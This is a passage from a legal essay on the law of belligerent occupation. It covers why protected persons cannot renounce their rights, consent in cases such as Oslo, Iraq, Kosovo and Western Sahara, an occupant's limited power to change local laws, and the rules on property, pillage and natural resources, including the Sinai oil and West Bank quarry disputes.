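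The ICRC had proposed that Article 8 prohibit only coerced renunciation of rights. Norway's delegate replied that coercion is extremely difficult to prove, because the power that obtained the renunciation would say the prisoner had agreed freely, and the prisoner, still in its hands, might confirm this. The conference unanimously adopted an absolute prohibition, mainly because reliable evidence of coercion would be lacking. The rule does not assume that people under occupation are unable to judge their own interests.

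The ICRC has kept this reading. Its 2016 Commentary on the First Geneva Convention, which contains the same article, explains that war can severely compromise free choice. The ICRC says its 2025 Commentary on the Fourth Convention applies a principle of good faith, under which the treaty's humanitarian purpose prevails over expediency. Collecting signatures to reduce an occupant's obligations would be hard to reconcile with that principle.

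Israel's Supreme Court relied on the article in 2005, although d'Argent wrote in 2013 that no court had yet applied it. *Expert Opinion on the Non-Renunciation of Rights Under International Humanitarian Law* (Cerone, 2017) discusses the case. Under the Israeli army's "early warning" procedure, soldiers who wanted to arrest a suspected militant could first have a Palestinian resident warn the suspect and the people with him. The judges held the procedure unlawful, even where the resident agreed and came to no harm, because the resident could not waive his rights and it was difficult in practice to tell free agreement from agreement under "overt or subtle pressure".

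### What the rule costs in freedom

Article 8 overrides the wishes of the people it protects. Some delegates in 1949 asked whether a treaty meant to protect individuals should take away such a basic liberty, and the conference accepted that the results would sometimes be harsh. D'Argent gives the example of a conscript who opposes the regime that drafted him. Once captured, he apparently cannot choose to join the other side, because his captors must treat him as a prisoner of war. D'Argent adds that this also serves governments, which do not want their soldiers to defect. He finds it paradoxical that the article recognises individuals as holders of rights but denies them control over those rights.

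The legal scholar René Provost avoids the paradox by treating the Convention's rules as standards of conduct for whoever holds power. On this view, a prisoner cannot release his captor from them, just as a tenant cannot release a landlord from fire regulations. d'Argent doubts that an international court would agree, since the ICJ has found that a treaty on consular relations gives individuals rights. But Provost's account describes well how Article 8 works in practice. Nobody has proposed punishing a person who renounces a right. The renunciation has no legal effect, and the occupant must still follow the rules.

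Cerone answers the objection by arguing that some of the Convention's rules already depend on what the person wants. Article 49 prohibits "forcible" transfers, and the drafters chose that word so that members of a persecuted minority could leave if they wished. A court then has to decide whether consent was real, as the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did for 35 non-Serb detainees whom Bosnian Serb forces held in a prison at Foča and then took away in supposed exchanges. There was evidence that detainees welcomed the exchanges and that some had asked for one. The trial judges concluded that the 35 had gone freely. The appeal judges disagreed, because the guards had beaten and threatened prisoners whom they were holding illegally, and people in that position had no "genuine choice".

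Cerone draws several practical tests from such cases and from the ICRC's guidance on prisoners who fear going home. It matters whether the proposal came from the protected person or the occupant, whether the person had enough information, and whether the occupant had made staying intolerable. A neutral third party should confirm the person's answer. Under these tests, a person's wishes can count when someone other than the occupant vouches for them, which answers much of the objection. The tests do not help the conscript who wants to change sides. The drafters accepted that the rule would leave people like him worse off because they thought exceptions would endanger many more people.

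### The Oslo Accords

The same problem arises when leaders sign for a whole population. In the Oslo Accords, the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) accepted an interim arrangement in which Palestinian authorities would run the main towns, while Israel kept full control of Area C, about 60 per cent of the West Bank. The parties left settlements, borders and Jerusalem to later negotiations. Defenders of Israel's position argue that, by signing, the PLO accepted Israeli control until the parties agreed on something else.

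Cerone points out that Articles 7 and 47 are relevant here. Article 8 is not, because it addresses individuals and the PLO signed as an organisation. In his view, the Accords must be interpreted consistently with the Convention where possible, and any clause that cannot be is void to the extent of the conflict, while the rest stands. Two parties could not change this by agreement, because they owe the Convention's obligations to every state that has joined it.

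In 2024 the International Court of Justice reached a similar result by interpreting the Oslo Accords. In the 1995 agreement, the parties had promised to exercise their powers with due regard to human rights and not to change the status of the territory before the final negotiations. The Accords also recognise the "legitimate rights" of the Palestinian people, which include self-determination. Reading the Accords in the light of Article 47 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, the Court concluded that the Accords "cannot be understood to detract from" Israel's obligations.

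On the Court's reasoning, Israel could not rely on the PLO's signature to justify something the Convention forbids, such as moving its own civilians into the territory. The Court did not treat the Accords as worthless, and a local authority may still take over schools or policing. The Court also did not strike down any clause or say what would happen if one plainly conflicted with the Convention.

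Three judges who voted against the finding that Israel's presence was unlawful thought that the majority had given too little weight to the Accords and to the Security Council's framework for a negotiated peace. Their criticism has some force, because a negotiator whose concessions have no legal effect has less to bargain with. But Article 47 protects people while an occupation lasts and does not prevent a peace treaty that ends the occupation on agreed borders, so the PLO could still negotiate the matters that Oslo had postponed.

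### Consent from a government

Articles 7 and 47 protect people only where the Convention applies, and there is no occupation if the host state genuinely consents to the foreign troops. The foreign army then has no occupant's duties, so the host government does not have to waive any particular right.

Iraq in June 2004 is a doubtful case. Security Council Resolution 1546 declared that the occupation would end, and two letters were annexed to it. In one, Ayad Allawi, the incoming prime minister, asked the American-led force to stay. In the other, the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, listed the force's tasks, including internment "for imperative reasons of security", a phrase from the article of the Convention that lets an occupant intern civilians. The force kept one of an occupant's most intrusive powers after the occupation had formally ended. Powell also promised that the force would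 respect the law of armed conflict, including the Geneva Conventions.

The occupying powers had appointed the Iraqi council that helped choose Allawi's government, and Iraqis could not vote in a national election until January 2005. Article 47 covers institutional changes that result from the occupation, and it would mean little if an occupant could create a government and then rely on its invitation. The Security Council's endorsement of Allawi's government is the best argument that its consent was valid. Iraq's consent became more convincing when elected governments asked the Council to renew the force's mandate in 2005, 2006 and 2007.

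In Kosovo, NATO used force to obtain consent. On 9 June 1999, after eleven weeks of bombing, Yugoslav and Serbian representatives signed a military agreement at Kumanovo to withdraw their forces from Kosovo and let in an international force with authority to take all necessary action. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a party obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter's principles. The Security Council had not authorised the bombing, and many lawyers considered it illegal. No international court decided whether it was. Yugoslavia sued several NATO members, but the ICJ held in 2004 that it had no jurisdiction.

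Indonesia gave in to a different kind of pressure. Its army had backed the militias that devastated East Timor after the 1999 vote, and President B. J. Habibie at first refused to admit foreign troops. The United States cut military ties, and international lenders warned that Indonesia's loans were at risk. Habibie accepted an international force on 12 September. Economic pressure does not make a treaty void under the Vienna Convention. The conference that drafted the convention condemned such pressure in a separate declaration but did not add it to Article 52. So although neither government had much choice, Habibie's consent was probably valid, while the Kumanovo agreement is open to challenge.

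The Security Council authorised both forces under Chapter VII of the Charter, which allows it to act without a state's consent, so the troops' presence did not depend on either signature alone. The two cases also show how poorly a government's consent can represent a territory's people. Yugoslav forces had driven hundreds of thousands of Albanians out of Kosovo, and most Albanians welcomed the foreign troops, though many Serbs there did not. The UN had never recognised Indonesia's annexation of East Timor, so it is doubtful that Indonesia had any right to give or refuse consent.

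### Presumed consent in Western Sahara

The Court of Justice of the European Union has considered when outsiders may treat a people as having consented. On 4 October 2024 it upheld the annulment of the decisions approving the European Union's trade and fisheries agreements with Morocco, which also covered Western Sahara. Morocco has controlled most of Western Sahara since Spain, the colonial power, left in 1975–76. The Polisario Front, which seeks the territory's independence, represents its people in UN negotiations. The Court relied on self-determination and on the rule that a treaty cannot bind a third party without its consent, and did not apply the law of occupation.

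EU officials had consulted people and organisations in the territory about the trade agreement. The judges held that this could not replace the consent of the people of Western Sahara. Most current inhabitants did not belong to that people, and most of its members lived elsewhere, many of them in refugee camps in Algeria.

But the Court also held that a people's consent need not be explicit. It may be presumed on the following conditions:

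- The agreement imposes no obligation on the people.
- The people themselves receive a specific, tangible, substantial and verifiable benefit from the use of the territory's natural resources, in proportion to that use.
- The agreement guarantees that the use is sustainable and provides for regular checks that the benefit arrives.

The judges found that the trade agreement imposed no obligation on the people but did not give them the benefit needed to presume their consent. The judges kept the agreement in force for another year to avoid disruption.

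This test is stricter than a consultation held by the power in control but weaker than asking the people. Under the Vienna Convention, a third state's assent to a treaty that gives it a right may be presumed only until that state indicates otherwise. The Court held that a movement claiming to represent the people cannot defeat the presumption merely by objecting. The people's legitimate representatives must show that the benefit or the system of checks is inadequate. It is therefore harder for a people without a state to refuse than it is for a state. The Geneva rule, by contrast, gives no weight to consent that would lower people's protection.

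The European Union and Morocco signed a new trade agreement on 3 October 2025, just before the year ended, and began to apply it provisionally. The agreement again gave preferential tariffs to goods from Western Sahara, and the EU promised funding for projects in the territory and aid for the refugees in Algeria. The European Commission considered these benefits enough to presume consent, but the Polisario Front rejected the agreement. At the end of October, the Security Council's Resolution 2797 made Morocco's proposal for autonomy under its own sovereignty the basis for negotiations, but still called for a solution that provides for the people's self-determination.

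## What laws an occupant may change, and for what reasons

People under occupation cannot sign away their protection, but the occupant still has to govern them and will often want to change their laws. Article 43 of the Hague Regulations requires the occupant to do all it can to restore and ensure public order, and to respect the laws already in force "unless absolutely prevented". The second duty reflects what lawyers call the conservationist principle, that an occupant is only a temporary custodian and should hand the country back with its laws and institutions largely as they were. The exception rests on necessity, which Arai-Takahashi warns occupants can stretch to cover policies they simply prefer.

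### Public safety or civil life

Only the French text of Article 43 is authentic. The usual English translation requires an occupant to ensure "public order and safety", but the French phrase, *l'ordre et la vie publics*, means public order and civil life. The French wording makes the occupant responsible for trade, transport, schools and other parts of daily life, as well as the policing that the English wording suggests. Lawyers now tend to follow the French, as *The Functional Beginning of Belligerent Occupation* notes.

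The French reading helps the inhabitants, because an occupant has not done its duty if the streets are quiet but the economy has collapsed. It also gives the occupant more power over them, since it may find a reason to regulate anything it must look after. The specialists whom the ICRC convened soon agreed that an occupant's authority is very broad. According to Ferraro, some read "absolutely prevented" as covering legal and material necessity as well as military necessity, which would let an occupant legislate on almost every aspect of life. A few objected that the phrase must still set some limit.

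### Whether Article 64 widens the power

The first paragraph of Article 64 of the Fourth Geneva Convention keeps the country's penal laws in force, but lets the occupant suspend or repeal those that threaten its security or obstruct the Convention. The second paragraph lets the occupant impose provisions that are "essential" to fulfil its obligations under the Convention, maintain orderly government, or protect its own forces, administration and lines of communication. One of the ICRC's experts argued that the power to suspend or repeal laws is not confined to penal laws, because Article 43 of the Hague Regulations covers all "the laws in force".

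One participant in the same meeting thought Article 64 enlarged the occupant's powers, because Article 43 only excuses an occupant that cannot comply with local law, whereas Article 64 authorises it to act. Others answered that Article 64 explains what counts as necessity under Article 43 and so limits it. Their reading is better, because the word "essential" in Article 64 sets a demanding standard and the Convention is expressly a supplement to the Hague Regulations. In 2024 the International Court of Justice also treated these powers as exceptional, and held that local civilian institutions in principle keep their authority to regulate.

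In practice, however, occupants' power to change laws grew in 1949, because the Fourth Geneva Convention gave them new duties concerning food, health and the care of children. An occupant may make the laws that are essential for carrying out those duties.

Mexico proposed in 1949 that an occupant should also be able to repeal laws that violated human rights, but the other delegates rejected this. Some of the ICRC's experts thought the answer had since changed, because a state bound by human rights treaties when it acts abroad is "absolutely prevented" from enforcing a law that breaches them, such as one that discriminates against women. Other experts replied that human rights law is largely a programme of social reform, so an occupant that could carry out all of it would have little left to conserve. The majority allowed particular changes but not a remodelling of the country's institutions,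 and some added that any change should stay as close as possible to local traditions.

### The two lawful motives

Article 64 lists purposes, but almost any law can be presented as serving orderly government. Israel's judges tried to set a clearer limit by asking whose interests the occupant had considered. The leading judgment is the Supreme Court's *Jam'iat Iscan Al-Ma'almoun v. Commander of the IDF Forces* (1983). A cooperative of Palestinian teachers had bought land north of Jerusalem to build homes for its members. The military government's planners rejected the scheme and later approved a road interchange up to 300 metres wide, which would take part of the land and bar construction on another part. The teachers argued that the roads served Israel and that, in any case, a temporary government could not build something permanent.

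Justice Aharon Barak, writing for a unanimous court, accepted the first argument as a statement of law. A military commander may weigh only his security interests in the territory and the needs of its civilian population. He may not consider "the national, economic and social interests of his own country" except where they affect one of these. His security interests in the territory are also narrower than national security in general. An occupant therefore may not build a road through occupied land merely to serve its own state.

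On the second argument, Barak weighed a military government's duty to care for the population as a proper modern government would against the fact that it is temporary and unelected. He concluded that it could make lasting investments in infrastructure if they benefited the inhabitants and did not substantially change the territory's fundamental institutions. It had to provide a minimum and could not exceed a maximum, but it was free to choose within those limits.

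The teachers lost on the facts. The government said that the number of cars in the West Bank had risen from 5,000 in 1970 to 30,000 in 1983, and that the old roads could not handle the traffic. It acknowledged that the new roads would also serve Israelis. The court found no reason to doubt that the planners had considered the needs of the territory, and noted that the teachers had offered no evidence to the contrary.

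In an earlier case about another road, the authorities had told the court that the whole network had a military purpose, but they did not mention this to Barak. He called the omission baffling but decided that it made no difference, because a military purpose would only have strengthened the government's case.

### How far local benefit can stretch

Eight months earlier, the Supreme Court of Israel had decided a tax case, *Aita v. Regional Commander of Judea and Samaria* (1983). After Israel introduced value added tax, its military commanders imposed a parallel tax in the West Bank and Gaza, and local traders challenged it. The judges held that an occupant may not tax the inhabitants for its own treasury. But they found that customary law did not absolutely ban new taxes, and that an occupant could act to keep some balance between the territory's economy and its own. The length of the occupation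 counted in the government's favour, since a population's needs change over the years.

The reasoning is coherent if one accepts that the two economies should remain open to each other. Goods and workers had moved between them since 1967, and a tax on only one side would have distorted that trade or required a customs barrier. But Israel had chosen to link the economies. If an occupant may legislate to manage the effects of its own policy, it can create the necessity it relies on. The argument that a long occupation justifies wider powers has the same problem, because the occupant's decision to stay helps make the occupation long.

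The court also widened the population whose benefit counted. In a 1972 case about Hebron's electricity supply, it treated the Israeli settlers of nearby Kiryat Arba as an addition to the local population and held that they were entitled to electricity too. If settlers are local inhabitants, a measure that benefits them can satisfy the test of local benefit.

In *The Occupation of Justice* (2002), the Israeli law professor David Kretzmer argued that Israel's Supreme Court invoked the inhabitants' benefit while usually accepting the authorities' account of what would benefit them, and that its judgments made the occupation appear legal. He thought that settlers could not belong to the population that the law of occupation protects. He also credited the court with some influence outside its judgments, because officials often compromised to avoid a ruling.

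The later history of the road in the teachers' case supports his criticism. It became part of Road 443, a main route between Jerusalem and Tel Aviv. After shooting attacks on Israeli cars, the army closed the West Bank section to Palestinian vehicles in 2002. In December 2009 the court held that a total ban was unlawful, because it turned a road that the government had justified as serving Palestinians into one that served only Israelis. The army reopened it to Palestinians in 2010, but because of the army's checkpoints and closed junctions, the road led to few places they wanted to go.

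### The 2024 opinion on extending Israeli law

When the International Court of Justice considered Article 64 in 2024, it did not examine whether Israel's intentions were good. Israel had largely replaced the law that was in force in the West Bank in 1967 with military orders. It tried Palestinians in military courts, while settlers there were subject to Israeli civilian law and courts. In East Jerusalem, Israel applied its domestic law in full.

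The judges tested these arrangements against the three purposes in Article 64. Israel could not justify them by the need to regulate the settlers' lives, because moving the settlers there had itself violated the Convention. Applying Israeli law to settlers throughout the West Bank, or to everyone in East Jerusalem, was also not "essential" for any of the three purposes. The judges then considered the Oslo Accords, which provide that Israel shall "continue" to carry certain responsibilities and "retain" necessary powers. This wording lets Israel keep some of the powers it already had as an occupant but gives it no new ones. The Court concluded that Israel had exercised its regulatory authority inconsistently with Articles 43 and 64.

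This reasoning closes the gap that the Hebron electricity case opened. An occupant cannot bring its own citizens into a territory unlawfully and then count their needs as a reason for new laws. The opinion gives less guidance on measures that serve Palestinians as well as Israelis, such as a road that both may use, because the judges did not need to decide how much benefit to the occupant's own side is too much.

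### Iraq and the attempt to transform a state

In Iraq, the occupying powers openly intended to change the country's political and economic system. On 26 March 2003, six days after the invasion began, the British Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, warned Prime Minister Tony Blair in writing that they needed a further Security Council resolution to authorise this. Without one, he said, the Hague and Geneva rules would apply, and these did not allow occupiers to make wide-ranging reforms of government or impose major structural economic reforms.

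Security Council Resolution 1483, adopted on 22 May, called on the occupying powers to promote the welfare of the Iraqi people through effective administration, and to work towards conditions in which Iraqis could freely determine their political future. It gave a UN Special Representative tasks that included promoting economic reconstruction and encouraging legal reform. But its fifth paragraph called on everyone concerned to comply fully with the Geneva Conventions and the Hague Regulations. The resolution can thus support either side of the argument over what the occupants could change.

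The Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), the occupants' civil administration under the American diplomat Paul Bremer, issued one hundred numbered orders before it dissolved in June 2004. Some are easy to defend. An order of June 2003 suspended the death penalty and parts of the old penal code and prohibited torture. Removing laws that enabled Saddam Hussein's courts to abuse prisoners fits the exception for laws that obstruct the Convention.

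Order 1, of 16 May 2003, removed members of the four highest ranks of the Ba'ath Party from public employment and banned them from it in future. It also removed ordinary full members from the top three layers of management in ministries, hospitals and universities. The CPA could cite its own security and Article 54 of the Convention, which preserves an occupant's right to remove public officials from their posts. The Allies had done something similar in Germany. But the CPA dismissed people mainly for their rank rather than their conduct, and tens of thousands lost their jobs, including many teachers. An occupant with a duty to keep schools and hospitals running would struggle to show that dismissals on that scale were essential. The order also came six days before Resolution 1483, so at the time its only possible legal basis was the law of occupation.

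Order 39, of 19 September 2003, is harder to justify. Iraqi law had largely reserved investment in the country's companies to Iraqis and other Arabs. The order opened nearly all sectors to full foreign ownership, but not the extraction of oil and other natural resources, and it let investors take their profits out of the country immediately. Foreigners could not buy land, but they could lease it for up to forty years. The preamble described a transition from a centrally planned economy to a market economy, and cited the wishes of the Iraqi Governing Council and a report by the UN Secretary-General.

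The defence of Order 39 is that Iraq's economy was in ruins, the Security Council wanted reconstruction, and foreign capital would help. The Iraqi Governing Council's support adds little in law, because the occupants had chosen its members and Article 47 of the Convention prevents an agreement with local authorities from reducing people's protection. The economic language in the Security Council's resolution mostly concerns the UN representative's tasks and does not mention ownership rules. Goldsmith had warned about reforms of this type. Full foreign ownership also may not have been the only way to bring in money for urgent repairs. Order 39 therefore probably went beyond what the occupants could lawfully do, unless one reads the word "welfare" very broadly.

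The occupants also dealt with other states in Iraq's name. Switzerland approved an agreement with Iraq on guarantees for exporters, and its foreign ministry argued in December 2003 that Article 43 lets an occupant conclude treaties for the occupied state. Ferraro reports that most of the experts disagreed. They argued that making treaties is an attribute of sovereignty, which an occupant lacks, and that a treaty could bind the country long after the troops had left. A minority replied that nobody can administer a modern territory without dealing with other states, and that an occupant may at least sign in its own name.

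### The debate on transformative occupation

Adam Roberts, an Oxford scholar of international relations, gave this kind of project its usual name in his 2006 article "Transformative Military Occupation". He meant occupations whose declared purpose is to change a state that has failed or been under tyrannical rule. The case for allowing them is strongest where the old institutions were criminal, as in Germany in 1945. Roberts looked to the flexibility in the existing rules, human rights law and Security Council decisions on particular cases, and did not propose a general right to transform.

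The experts in Ferraro's record unanimously held that transformative occupation has no basis in the law of occupation. An occupant is not neutral, they reasoned, and decisions about a country's basic institutions belong to its own legitimate authorities. They then examined five reasons that occupants often give:

| Reason | Conclusion of most experts |
|---|---|
| Human rights law | Permits particular changes but not a general remodelling |
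| Approval by the local population | May make a policy more legitimate but cannot make it lawful |
| A long occupation | Permits development to meet changing needs but not new institutions |
| A failed state | Permits the occupant to restore institutions but not to redesign them |
| A Security Council resolution | Can authorise transformation |

The experts said that even in a failed state, an occupant may not turn a monarchy into a republic or a federal state into a unitary one. One expert objected that nobody should have to restore an absolute monarchy, and others vigorously disagreed. Another distinguished between promoting economic development, which the law may require, and introducing a completely different kind of economy, which it forbids. Under that distinction, Order 39 would be forbidden.

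There is disagreement about how explicitly the Security Council must authorize an occupant to depart from occupation law. If implied permission is enough, Resolution 1483 might cover much of what the Coalition Provisional Authority did in Iraq. If the Council must expressly set the rules aside, the resolution covers very little, since its fifth paragraph reaffirms them. The stricter view is more persuasive when a state governs people without their consent, because a vague permission lets the occupant interpret its own powers.

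### Checking a benevolent motive

An occupant almost always says that its laws are for the inhabitants' good, and the experts observed that occupants usually conclude that their own measures are lawful, whatever the criteria. One expert proposed a litmus test, which Dinstein has also defended. If the occupant has no similar law at home, one should presume that its concern for the occupied population is not genuine. Having a similar law at home does not prove that the concern is genuine, since a law that suits the occupant's own country may be wrong for another.

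The test catches only some of the questionable measures described above. In September 2003 the CPA capped Iraq's income tax at 15 per cent, well below the top American rate, so the cap would have failed. The value added tax in the West Bank and Gaza would have passed because Israel had the same tax, even though Israel's own interest in matching rates was the reason for suspicion. Order 39 would also have largely passed, since the United States allows foreigners to own most kinds of company.

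Evidence about motive does sometimes come out. In 1979 the Israeli Supreme Court considered an order that took private land near Nablus for the settlement of Elon Moreh. The army's chief of staff said the settlement was necessary for security. A former chief of staff swore that the site had no security value, the defence minister was known to disagree with the decision, and the settlers told the court that they had come for religious reasons and meant to stay. The judges found that the main motive was political and cancelled the order. In the teachers' case, by contrast, the government held all the information about the planning.

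Some experts wanted the inhabitants themselves to judge, through a representative body that would take part in decisions. Others doubted that such a body could work if its influence depended on the occupant's good faith. Nearly all agreed that an outside body should supervise, but they disagreed about which one. Some proposed the UN, which one participant thought lacked impartiality. Others proposed the ICRC, which has the legal knowledge but no power to enforce anything and usually works in confidence.

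An outside reviewer can more easily check a measure's effects than the intentions behind it. Records can show who uses the road, where the tax revenue goes and whether a later government can undo the law. The International Court of Justice took this approach to land in 2024, when it looked at who benefited from the public property that Israel had taken. The method's weakness is that effects appear late. By the time the Israeli court ruled on the closure of Road 443, 26 years had passed since it rejected the teachers' petition, and the interchange had long been built on their land.

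## Property and natural resources: use without ownership

An occupant that left a country's laws alone could still impoverish it by selling its timber and oil. Article 55 of the Hague Regulations therefore treats the occupant as only the "administrator and usufructuary" of the state's buildings, land, forests and farms. It may use them and take their yield, but it must preserve their capital. Usufruct comes from Roman private law, under which a man might leave his widow the use of a farm for life and the farm itself to his son. She could eat or sell the crops but could not sell the field.

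### Yield and capital

Suppose a state forest contains 1,000,000 cubic metres of timber and grows by 2 per cent a year. An occupant that cuts 20,000 cubic metres a year takes exactly the annual growth. After ten years it has taken 200,000 cubic metres, and the forest still contains 1,000,000. If it cuts 50,000 a year, the forest shrinks, and so does its annual growth. After ten years only about 670,000 cubic metres remain, and the occupant has taken capital that it had no right to.

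Suppose the state also owns an oil field of 100 million barrels. In ten years, the occupant would use up half the oil if it pumped 5 million barrels a year, and a tenth if it pumped 1 million. Any pumping depletes the field, so on a strict reading of Article 55 the occupant may not pump at all.

Clagett and Johnson (1978), in *May Israel as a Belligerent Occupant Lawfully Exploit Previously Unexploited Oil Resources*, describe a French case that applied the rule to a forest. During the First World War, a contractor named Falck cut trees under contracts with the German occupation authorities, in breach of French forestry regulations. A court in Nancy ruled for him in 1926, citing the necessities of modern warfare. The Court of Cassation reversed the decision a year later because the occupant and its contractors had to respect the pre-war limits on cutting. Occupants have often ignored such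 limits. *The interrelation of the law of occupation and economic, social and cultural rights* (2008) cites the East Timorese truth commission's finding that over-exploitation during the Indonesian occupation almost ended the territory's production of sandalwood.

Private law systems differ on whether a usufructuary may extract minerals. Roman lawyers let a usufructuary open new mines, apparently because they believed that metals grew back. The French Civil Code lets a usufructuary work existing mines but not open new ones, and English law has a similar "open-mine rule". Prussia's highest court held in 1846 that minerals are part of the land's substance, so a usufructuary may keep only the interest on the proceeds. Under that rule, an occupant that sold 5 million barrels from the imaginary oil field at a profit of $10 each and invested the money at 4 per cent would keep $2 million a year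 and owe the owner the $50 million. Article 55 does not mention minerals, so lawyers have argued about which of these rules it adopts.

### Public and private property

Article 55 applies to land and buildings that belong to the state. The Hague Regulations treat other kinds of property differently, as their text in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Hague Convention IV* (1907) sets out:

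| Property | What the occupant may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Private property in general (Articles 46 and 52) | Requisition goods and services, but never confiscate | Only for the needs of the occupying army, in proportion to the country's resources, and for cash or a receipt |
| Private vehicles, communications equipment and munitions (Article 53) | Seize | Return them and settle compensation at the peace |
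| State cash, securities and movable goods that can serve military operations (Article 53) | Take possession | The property must strictly belong to the state |
| State land, buildings and forests (Article 55) | Use, and take the yield | Preserve the capital |
| Property of towns, churches, schools, charities and museums (Article 56) | Treat as private property | Applies even if the state owns it |

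The International Court of Justice held in 2024 that the ban on confiscating private property has no exceptions, even for military need. State land has weaker protection, which gives an occupant a reason to classify land as the state's. The judges cited UN investigators who had found that Israel took over 2 million dunams (about 2,000 square kilometres) in Area C after 1967. Some of it would count as private, but Israel declared it state land through a selective reading of the local law. Almost all the state land went to settlers. Even genuine public land must serve the local population or, exceptionally, the needs of the occupying army. The Court found that Israel had breached Articles 46, 52 and 55.

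### Pillage

An army officer who takes a farmer's truck for military transport and gives him a receipt is using a power that the Regulations grant. If the officer sends the truck home to his brother, he commits pillage, the taking of property in war without such a legal basis. Article 28 of the Regulations forbids pillage even in a town taken by assault, and Article 47 forbids it in occupied territory. Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention repeats the ban. In its 1958 Commentary, the ICRC read that article as requiring states to prevent and stop looting by individuals, as well as not to order or authorise it.

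The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission had to decide how far that duty goes. It found that Ethiopia had not tried to stop people from looting an area it occupied. But it accepted that no occupant could have prevented every theft, and held Ethiopia responsible for 75 per cent of the pillage. The figure is a rough judgment, though it spares claimants from having to prove who took each item.

Governments can also pillage through official orders. The Nuremberg tribunal held in 1946 that an occupied country's economy can be made to pay only the expenses of the occupation, and no more than it can reasonably bear. In 1956 a Singapore court applied this rule to privately owned oil in Sumatra that Japan had taken to supply its armed forces and civilians throughout the war. The judges held that oil still in the ground was not munitions, which Japan could have seized under Article 53, and that the owners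 had never lost their title.

### New oil wells in the Gulf of Suez

When Israel captured Sinai from Egypt in 1967, it gained the working oil field of Abu Rhodeis, which by 1974 was reportedly meeting 55 per cent of Israel's needs. Israel returned the field in 1975, after the United States had agreed to make oil available for it to buy. Israel then began drilling in unexploited parts of the eastern Gulf of Suez, where Egypt had granted a concession to the American company Amoco, and found oil in commercial quantities in November 1977. According to Sabel (2022), in *The Legality of Israeli Exploitation of Oil from Sinai*, an occupant's reasonable use of existing state wells is uncontroversial, but new wells are disputed.

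The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Law on Israel's Right to Develop New Oil Fields* (1977), dated 1 October 1976, had already set out the case against Israel. It noted that the French, Italian, Dutch and several other civil codes forbid a usufructuary to open new mines. It also cited the Nuremberg and Singapore decisions, under which an occupant may take property only for the needs of the occupation. Finally, it argued that Israel had to respect Amoco's concession, since even a new sovereign would have to.

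Israel replied in August 1977 with a Ministry of Foreign Affairs memorandum, published in 1978 as *Memorandum of law on the Right to Develop New Oil Fields*. It argued that the law forbids only wanton waste of public resources. It also argued that a line between old and new wells would be arbitrary, because neighbouring wells often draw on the same underground pool, and would stop an occupant from producing oil that the territory's economy needed.

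Clagett and Johnson, two Washington lawyers, sided with the State Department. They answered that more wells drain a pool faster, and that the Israeli argument is irrelevant where the pools are separate. "Wanton waste" is a usable standard for forests, because their growth shows how much cutting is too much, but there is no such measure for an oil field. Article 43 already lets the occupant act where the local economy really depends on extraction. German law allows a usufructuary to open new mines, but the owner can insist on an agreed plan or ask a court to impose one. A government that has lost its territory can do neither. They also warned that oil gives an occupant a reason to stay.

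The American position is stronger, though the line between old and new wells does not follow from the duty to preserve capital, since an old well empties the field too. The line makes better sense as a way to hold the occupant to the legitimate government's earlier choices about how fast to use up the country's resources. No court ruled on the dispute. Israel handed over the Alma field, which it had discovered in the Gulf, under its 1979 peace treaty with Egypt. According to the JTA news report *U.S. Notes with Satisfaction Israel's Return of Oilfields*, the Israeli government agreed to the handover on condition that the United States would sell it oil for fifteen years.

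### The West Bank quarries

In 2009 the Israeli organisation Yesh Din asked Israel's Supreme Court to stop Israeli companies from quarrying in Area C of the West Bank. The court, sitting as the High Court of Justice, rejected the petition in December 2011 (*HCJ 2164/09*). Israeli companies owned ten quarries there, eight of them active. According to the military's Civil Administration, 94 per cent of their output went to Israel, but Yesh Din's account of the case, also titled *HCJ 2164/09*, cites an Interior Ministry figure of 75 per cent. Together, the West Bank's quarries supplied about a quarter of the stone and gravel that Israel's building industry used.

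The judges first gave procedural reasons. Israel and the PLO had agreed in 1995 to leave the quarries open while responsibility passed gradually to the Palestinians, the petition did not distinguish between individual quarries, and Yesh Din had come to court decades after quarrying began. They considered Article 55 anyway. Under American, British and Canadian military manuals, an occupant may work mines, or at least use them without reducing their value. The state forecast that Israel would take an average of 7.2 million tons a year for fifteen years and 11.2 million a year for fifteen more. The total, 276 million tons, is about 0.4 per cent of an estimated 65.1 billion. The judges concluded that such limited use did not deplete the capital.

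This reasoning changes the rule, because stone does not grow back and even a small loss of capital is still a loss. It would make almost any extraction lawful if the deposit were large enough. The British manual that the judges quoted also limits mining to "what is necessary or usual". Most or all of the quarries had opened after the occupation began, and the judges acknowledged that scholars disagreed about whether an occupant may open new ones. The judges relied instead on the length of the occupation, which they thought required the law to adapt so that the economy did not stagnate.

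They also found that the quarries benefited the local population, which matters because an occupant may not act for its own country's economic interests. The quarries employed about 200 Palestinians and paid some 25 million shekels in royalties in 2009. After Yesh Din sued, the state decided to record the royalties separately and spend them on the Civil Administration's work for the area. But Article 48 already requires an occupant that collects a territory's taxes to pay for administering it, so spending the royalties this way may save the occupant money without giving the inhabitants anything extra. Yesh Din's lawyer, Michael Sfard, called the quarrying pillage in a news report that Global Policy Forum reposted.

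The case did lead officials to recommend that the state should not generally approve new quarries that would produce mainly for Israel, and the judges endorsed this.

### Permanent sovereignty and the Congo

Article 55 protects property "belonging to the hostile State", which is awkward where the property should return to a people without a state. Since the 1950s the UN General Assembly has developed a principle of permanent sovereignty over natural resources, under which peoples as well as states have the right to decide how to develop, use and conserve their resources. The Assembly adopted its main declaration on the principle in 1962 by 87 votes to 2, and both main human rights covenants contain a similar right. In 1974 the Assembly declared that peoples under foreign occupation have a right to full compensation for the depletion of their resources. A study by the law professor Blaine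 Sloan, in the United Nations' *Permanent Sovereignty over National Resources in the Occupied Palestinian and Other Arab Territories* (1983), traces the principle's history and concludes that it was no longer in doubt, although states disagreed about its content.

In *DRC v. Uganda* (2005), the ICJ accepted that permanent sovereignty over natural resources is a principle of customary law, but did not apply it. The court found no credible evidence that Uganda's government had a policy of exploiting Congo's resources, though Ugandan officers and soldiers had looted gold, diamonds and other resources in the east of the country. It instead held Uganda responsible for pillage by its soldiers anywhere in Congo and, as the occupant of Ituri, for failing to prevent looting by others there.

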